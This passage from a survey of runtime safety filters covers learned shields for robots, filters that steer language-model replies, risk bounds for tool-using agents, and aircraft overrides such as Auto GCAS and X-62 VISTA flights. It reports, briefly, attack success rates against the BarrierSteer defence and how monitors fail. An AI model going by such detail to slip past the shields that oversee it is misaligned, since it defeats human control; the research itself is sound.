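The user can also choose which failure to avoid while the robot is running, with an image in *AnySafe* (2025) or a written instruction in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026). *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) reports obstacle-avoidance tests of such a filter on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with the filter running on an external graphics processor.

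The encoder, the prediction, the classifier and the value function are all learned, and the invariance proof depends on every one of them. The encoder can give different situations the same latent state, which better predictions cannot fix. Suppose the car's encoder preserves its distance from the wall but not its speed. At 40 metres, a car going 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop and one going 25 m/s needs 62.5, but the filter must respond the same way to both. It either lets the fast car get closer to the wall or stops the slow one unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues point out that a latent state can be sufficient for predicting a robot's reward and still lack information needed for safety.

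### How many safe actions a latent filter refuses

In theory, a designer can transfer a certificate from the latent state to the true state by adding two margins. One covers errors in the predicted latent state, and the other covers differences in safety between situations that share a latent state (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*). But calculating these margins requires the true state, and the designer often has only a log of actions labelled safe or unsafe.

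Mootz and colleagues use such a log to measure how conservative a filter must be when it relies on a latent state. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all ten to block the unsafe one. The *overlap* is the share of all safe actions that lie in cells that also contain unsafe actions. It is also the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can reject while blocking every unsafe action in the log.

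In a test from November 2026, a planner pushes a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. The paper compares three sources for the filter's latent state: the planner's own world model, a world model trained on the safety labels as well, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Conformal calibration sets each filter to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

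| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all runs ended at a wall and 11 per cent at the block. The separate encoder reduced the last two rates to 6 and 1 per cent.

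An acceptable average can hide a high failure rate on one type of hazard. The filter on the planner's world model met the overall 2 per cent target, yet accepted 15 per cent of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair.

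The results come from one maze and one world model. The 2 per cent applies to a single action, and a run can have up to 60 actions. The calibration data contain random actions, so the bound does not strictly cover the actions a planner proposes.

### What a perfect world model would achieve

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (November 2026), Bolla gave the filter an exact copy of the simulator as its world model, so the model did not have to be learned. The robots follow vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushes an object it should leave alone by more than 5 millimetres or exerts a force above 200 newtons.

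At each decision, the filter simulates the policy's next half-second of movement. If it finds a violation, it simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy and executes the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries two fallback movements that lift the arm. The filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. On one set of longer tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent, while the share of completed tasks fell from 88 to 83 per cent.

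Six per cent of those runs remained unsafe even with a perfect model. The filter checks only the next half second and does not require the movement to end in an invariant set, so it can allow a movement that leaves no safe way to continue.

Small errors in the objects' positions removed much of the benefit. In one set of tasks, artificial errors with a median of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 per cent of the safety gain. In the longer tasks they removed 34 per cent, though that loss was within the statistical uncertainty. Bolla then had a neural network read the positions from pixels. Its median error for the objects the robot should leave alone was only 0.56 millimetres, but it kept 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than artificial errors of a similar median size. The median did not reflect occasional large errors, and the network was much less accurate for the objects the robot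 was handling. At a quarter of the decisions, the errors made it look as if a violation had already happened, so the filter had nothing left to prevent.

Learned models had a different weakness. Bolla trained networks to predict which movements would be unsafe. Given one safe and one unsafe movement from anywhere in the data, the best networks rated the unsafe one as riskier 86 per cent of the time. When both movements started from the same state, they did so only about 56 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. A network that never received the proposed movement did just as well on the first test. The networks had therefore learned mainly to recognise dangerous states, but a shield has to choose between actions from the same state.

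The simulator is still too slow to be a practical shield. It took 5 to 8 seconds on average to find a replacement, while the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second. Comparing the policy's first choice with only the fallback movements may be faster. This came within 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety, though it still used the exact simulator.

### A conversation as a dynamical system

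*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposed extending safety filters to conversations between people and AI systems. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to fetch a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal one and later put it in the microwave. The safe reply is to ask for a microwave-safe bowl from the start, much as the car has to brake while the road ahead is still clear.

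Each part of the braking car's safety proof has a counterpart in their proposal:

| Part of the proof | Braking car | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | The AI's internal representation of the interaction |
| Action | Acceleration | The next word, sentence or online operation |
| Disturbance | Gusts or worn brakes | Anything the person might plausibly do |
| Model | Equations of motion | A learned prediction of how the interaction will develop |
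| Failure set | Positions beyond the line | States in which the AI infers that the person may have come to serious harm |
| Fallback | Full braking | A learned policy that aims only to prevent harm |

The safety value of a state is again the smallest margin the AI can guarantee, now against the worst behaviour in a declared set of human actions. Bajcsy and Fisac use the same induction as for the car to prove that if the fallback can keep the first state safe and the person stays within the declared set, the filtered conversation never enters the failure set, whatever the AI's ordinary policy proposes.

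The failure set in this theorem is defined by what the AI infers, not by what happens to the person, so a conversation still counts as safe if a remark hurts someone and the AI does not recognise it. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for the definition of harm: rules written by designers, common sense that a language model has learned from its training data, explicit feedback such as a warning about an allergy, and needs that the AI infers from a person's behaviour. None of these gives a boundary as clear as the line in front of the wall.

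The limit on human behaviour is also hard to justify. Physics restricts how hard the car can brake, but nothing comparable restricts what a person does after reading a message. If the declared set includes every possible action, few useful conversations may pass the test. If it excludes reckless behaviour, the guarantee does not cover reckless people. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because it is extremely hard to say how uncertain a learned model is.

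### Steering a reply while the model writes it

Uncertainty about the state and its dynamics is less of a problem within a single reply from a language model, which writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats every partial text as a state of a finite Markov chain, and the language model itself supplies the exact transition probabilities. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to work through one by one. The paper also points out that one safe reply proves little, because the language model may still give harmful replies a considerable probability.

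*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) reduces the state to the language model's internal representation of the latest token. A classifier for offensive language defines failure, and a second network learns to predict whether the reply will become offensive. When it predicts that the reply will, a filter tries small random changes to the representation and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. The warning came on average 7 to 10 tokens before the end of the harmful text. Steering made 54 to 85 per cent of otherwise offensive replies inoffensive, depending on the language model.

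The same classifier defined failure and scored the results, so the scores do not establish whether the replies were harmless by any other standard. Some replies made little sense, including one that asked readers to put themselves in a snowstorm's shoes. The theory also has a gap, because a shield needs the value under the best possible intervention, and the learned value predicts what happens without intervention. A low value therefore does not establish whether a safe correction exists.

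*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers of the model's internal state as barrier functions and projects that state back towards the safe side. It proves that the projected state meets the barrier condition, but the proof assumes that the state locally obeys ḣ = u, where h is the internal state and u is the filter's correction. Under this assumption, the filter can move the state in any direction by any amount, so a suitable correction almost always exists. The real network turns the corrected state into a token and computes a new internal state from it, and the theorem doesn't cover the long-run result of repeating this.

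The method still works fairly well in practice. On one model, it cut the success rate of nine known kinds of attack from 51 to 0.8 per cent, and that of attacks designed to get around the defence from 74 to 20 per cent. On another model, it cut the success rate of the latter attacks only from 70 to 53 per cent. The smallest model's score on a mathematics test dropped from 25 to 13 per cent, although Tran and colleagues describe the models' other abilities as preserved. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers internal states, not the generated text, and holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended meaning of safety.

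Filters can also work on whole turns of a conversation. *TRACE* (2026) describes NBF-LLM, which learns a barrier function from recorded dialogues and blocks turns that it predicts would make the conversation unsafe.

### When refusing is not a fallback

Most safeguards for language models respond to danger by refusing to answer. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that refusal can cause harm, for example when a language model steering a car stops issuing commands in front of an obstacle. They train a small language model to judge whether an action leaves a way back to safety and to supply the recovery action. The model learns from simulated outcomes, such as collisions, rather than from labeled text.

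In the driving task, the language model receives a written description of the road and the obstacles. With the learned recovery policy in control, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version given the exact state succeeded in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent. The learned monitor recognised only 56 per cent of the cases in which its own recovery policy went on to fail. This is the larger problem for a safety proof, because Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem holds with a weak fallback only if the monitor correctly predicts whether that fallback will work.

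In another task, the language model could only advise a simulated driver. The filter cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent for an ordinary driver, and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent for one who listened only to urgent-sounding advice. The filter received the correct manoeuvre from the exact-state solution, so the test measured only how well it timed and worded the advice. The driver was also a language model, and real people may react differently.

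The training needs a simulator that reports whether an action led to harm. Engineers can build one for a car on a flat road, but no one has a reliable simulator of how a conversation will affect a person's life.

### Agents that act through software tools

The premises are easier to satisfy when a language model acts through a fixed set of software commands. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces the state to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by engineers, such as whether the agent has permission to write files or is inside a protected directory. The actions are types of command, and failure means the agent has executed a harmful command that it cannot undo. The fallback stops the agent and hands control to a human, which is safe as long as nothing bad happens while the agent is idle.

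The shield estimates the transition probabilities from logs of earlier runs and surrounds them with a confidence set. It then computes an upper bound on the risk of failure within k steps from state s:

V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over probabilities p in the confidence set, of Σ p(s′) · V̄ₖ₋₁(s′)

The bound is 1 in failure states and 0 once the agent has stopped. This shield assumes that the controller will later behave as dangerously as the shield permits, whereas Könighofer and colleagues' shield assumed that it would behave as safely as possible. Because of this worst-case assumption, the shield enforces the overall limit without keeping a record of earlier risks, and in the four-step example it would forbid the risky action entirely. The bound holds for every controller behind the shield, so a company can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

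In tests with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, no unsafe outcome occurred in 1,050 runs. If the runs were independent and alike, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3 per cent. In a simulated file system, the shield stayed within its bound even when a hazard arose that had never appeared in the logs. The confidence set allows some probability for every outcome on the engineers' list, including those nobody has observed. A baseline that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified the same system as safe, and failed.

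The list must therefore include every possible result of a command, and the yes-or-no facts must capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei calculate that if omitted history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of η at each step, the risk bound over T steps rises by up to Tη/2. For a 20-step task and η = 0.01, that adds up to 10 percentage points, far more than most designers would accept for an irreversible command.

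## How have runtime overrides performed in aircraft and vehicles?

Some runtime overrides have been in service for years, but they back up human operators rather than learned controllers. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

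### How Auto GCAS decides when to take over

The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if the automatic recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. This is the same test as the braking car's, with a pull-up instead of a full stop. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 141 metres of height if it takes one second to roll level. If it then pulls up with an acceleration of 40 m/s², it follows a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres and loses another 293 metres. It therefore needs 434 metres to recover, and would need 673 metres in a 60-degree dive at the same speed.

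The prediction has errors, so the designer adds a buffer. In the 45-degree dive, adding 100 metres to the buffer makes the system take control 0.7 seconds earlier. But fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, and a large buffer would interrupt them when they are in no danger. The U.S. Air Force therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates a NASA design for a general aviation airplane on how well it prevents collisions and how often it activates unnecessarily, which the paper calls "protection" and "nuisance".

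According to NASA, Auto GCAS first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it locks the controls, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot once the jet has cleared the terrain. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system. This helps if the system is wrong, but it violates the safety proof's assumption that the shield makes the final decision about which action the aircraft executes.

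### Aircraft and pilots saved

AGCAS had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s by the US Air Force Safety Center's latest official count, reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The most common cause was spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose their sense of which way is up. In December 2026, the head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The F-16 total is the same as in 2022, so either the system has saved no F-16 since then or the company has not updated its figure.

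These rescues are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot near the ground would be unlikely to survive without it. The totals do not give a success rate, because they leave out any failures or unnecessary takeovers. Even if the system had worked every time it was needed, 15 successes would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18 per cent. Rescues are also very rare for any one jet, since more than 600 F-16s carried the system in 2020.

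The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. There have been too few rescues to confirm that estimate.

US Navy jets have so far relied on a system that only warns the pilot, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A warning cannot help a pilot who has passed out. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy now plans to install the automatic system on both Super Hornets and Growlers.

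Auto GCAS shows that engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that work on a fast aircraft in daily use. Its record is much weaker evidence about learned controllers, although the safety proof is the same whether a pilot or a neural network is flying. Pilots try to avoid the ground, so they rarely need the shield. A badly trained network might head for the ground many times in one flight, and each time an error in the terrain map or the prediction could cause a crash.

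### What engineers have to show

Hobbs and colleagues see run time assurance, the aerospace name for shielding, becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems, with examples in road vehicles, air traffic control, spacecraft and robot arms. They also consider it a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers. The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard practice for run time assurance, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems more generally in 2021. The standard gives developers and regulators a common way to describe the architecture, but developers still have to produce the evidence for a particular aircraft.

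That evidence must first show that the monitor recognises danger while the fallback can still succeed, even with the largest sensor and prediction errors the designers allow for. For Auto GCAS, this depends on the jet's position, the terrain map and the predicted recovery path. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the recovery gets longer. They also note that checking a path only at separate moments does not strictly prove it safe in between, although they consider such checks good enough for most practical purposes.

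The switch must then hand over in time, whatever the main controller is doing. If the learned controller crashes a computer it shares with the switch, the switch cannot hand over, even if the monitor is perfect. In the NASA drone tests that Ancel (2024) describes, the run time assurance software works independently of the unassured autopilot. The rule for handing control back also needs evidence, whether it waits for a specified release condition (a *latched* design, in Hobbs and colleagues' terms) or only for the system to return to the safe set (*unlatched*).

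The fallback must succeed from every state in which the monitor may trigger it. For a jet, that means every permitted combination of speed, weight and attitude, including when the jet is already in a roll.

Certifying a runtime override can be much easier than certifying the learned controller, because none of the override's parts has to be good at the task. A pull-up is one manoeuvre with a clear purpose, while a neural network trained for air combat may respond differently in each of countless situations. The advantage shrinks where no simple fallback exists. A car on a busy motorway cannot always stop safely in its lane, so its fallback may have to change lanes and predict what other drivers will do, which is a large part of driving.

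### Learned controllers on a fighter jet

Most tests of shields over learned controllers take place in simulation. Flights of the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test experimental controllers, are an exception. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found the trips "disconcerting" because things still seem to be going wrong at first and only slowly improve. But he says they protected the aircraft so well that flights with "completely unproven robots" carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

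The first AI flights, in late 2022, lasted more than 17 hours in total, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). Even with no crashes in 17 hours, the true rate could still be one crash every six hours. The U.S. Air Force reports that in the later dogfights against a crewed aircraft, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. This is a good sign for the AI, but it is little evidence of how well the switch works, and it doesn't show how often the automatic safety trips intervened.

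Two programmes ran more tests in April 2026. In one, an AI agent used an infrared sensor to intercept a live target, and the jet completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The other came closer to testing a shield. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the programme put another company's autonomous agent on the aircraft and tried out "enhanced safety rules" that keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits. Neither account gives flight hours, the number of overrides or any failures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents flew safely by themselves or the safety rules kept correcting them.

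### A barrier function against a determined pilot

A September 2024 test on the same jet provides better evidence about a shield, although the controller was a person. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had a pilot try to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity, or g). They describe the test as the first use of a barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

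The fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The shield simulates this turn to compute a backup barrier function h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's, as AutoSafe does, but gives the fallback the weight

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

The constant β sets how early the fallback starts to take over. The fallback's weight λ is 5 per cent when βh is 3, 37 per cent when βh is 1, and 100 per cent at the edge of the safe set. In the model, this keeps the aircraft in the set whatever the pilot does. The shield does not need the gradient of h, which would take a lot of computation for an aircraft model with eight state variables.

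The aircraft flew five times and completed all 14 planned tests. In one test, the shield had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. The jet stayed within both limits, and the pilot kept some control throughout. In another test, the pilot tried several times in ten minutes to cross a boundary on the map, and the shield turned the jet away each time, even when this meant rolling against the pilot's command.

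The load factor exceeded its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The shield restricted only the command, on the assumption that the aircraft would follow it with a simple lag and never overshoot. Singletary and colleagues count these tests as successes and suggest an extra margin or a better model of the actuators. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the shield began to act relatively far from the floor. A stronger fallback near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

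The formal guarantee covers a simplified aircraft, a point mass flying without wind. The flights therefore tested whether the shield still works when the model is wrong in ordinary ways, and it mostly did. Because the pilot repeatedly forced the shield to act, the 14 tests provide more evidence about it than many uneventful hours would. They don't show how well it would work with a neural network, which can change its commands faster than a human can move a stick.

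### What switching does to a learned controller

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes real flights in which a human operator switched a neural network's control of a small aircraft on and off while the network kept running in the background. One of the network's inputs was the time since the start of the engagement. This soon exceeded the values used in training, and the network's behaviour became unpredictable. The researchers removed the input, which the network did not need. A shield that hands control back could cause the same problem, so the developer has to test the controller after interruptions as well as in continuous flight.

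The network also kept swinging the aircraft's nose from side to side, both in simulation and in flight, and the researchers could not fully explain why. A shield that checked only for collisions would allow this motion because it is strange but not unsafe.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) is unusual in reporting how often its shield acted. The paper tests learned controllers for a drone, apparently in simulation. On the first of five missions, one controller succeeded in 6 or 7 of 36 attempts without the shield and in 19 or 20 with it. Over all five missions, its shield intervened almost seven times per attempt on average, and its barrier rule was active for about 13 seconds. The controller still failed in 86 of 180 attempts. The drone therefore relied on its shield routinely, which would not be clear from the success rate alone.

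### Assisted racing in a simulator

Some drivers turn off lane-keeping assistance because it makes the car bounce between the lane markings, even though it reduces lane departures. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) mentions this problem and tests a gentler kind of shield. In the study, 83 people used a real steering wheel and pedals in a driving simulator to race one opponent around a virtual Silverstone circuit.

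The shield relies on a neural network that estimates Q(x, u), the smallest safety margin the car will ever have if it takes action u now and the safest actions afterwards. The highest value of Q over all actions is the safety value V(x). The shield executes the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where γ is at least 0 and below 1. If γ were 0.9, for example, the margin could shrink by at most 10 per cent per step. The comparison shield used the same network but left the driver alone until V reached zero, then took over completely.

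Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with one of the shields or none, and another five without help. The gentler shield kept failures close to zero. Its group left the track significantly less often than the unassisted group and had significantly fewer failures overall. Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the groups, and no safety measure differed significantly between the two shields. One likely reason for the collision result is that the network had not trained against an opponent that tried to cause a crash. Training against such an opponent would have made the shield so cautious that overtaking became impossible.

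The two shields differed more in how they felt to drive with:

| | Gentle shield | Last-moment shield |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The gentle shield intervened more often but changed less, like the ten-step filter on the quadrotor. Drivers using it reported significantly more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than those with the last-moment shield. Oh and colleagues also conclude that it does not reduce the sense of control compared with driving unassisted, but the evidence for this is weaker. The unassisted group had the highest average score, and with 25 to 29 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small reduction in the sense of control.

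The safety results are also purely empirical, because nobody verified the network. Participants felt no motion and could crash without getting hurt, which may have encouraged them to take risks they would avoid on a real track. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers who use the shield for a long time may rely on it and fail to develop their own skills.
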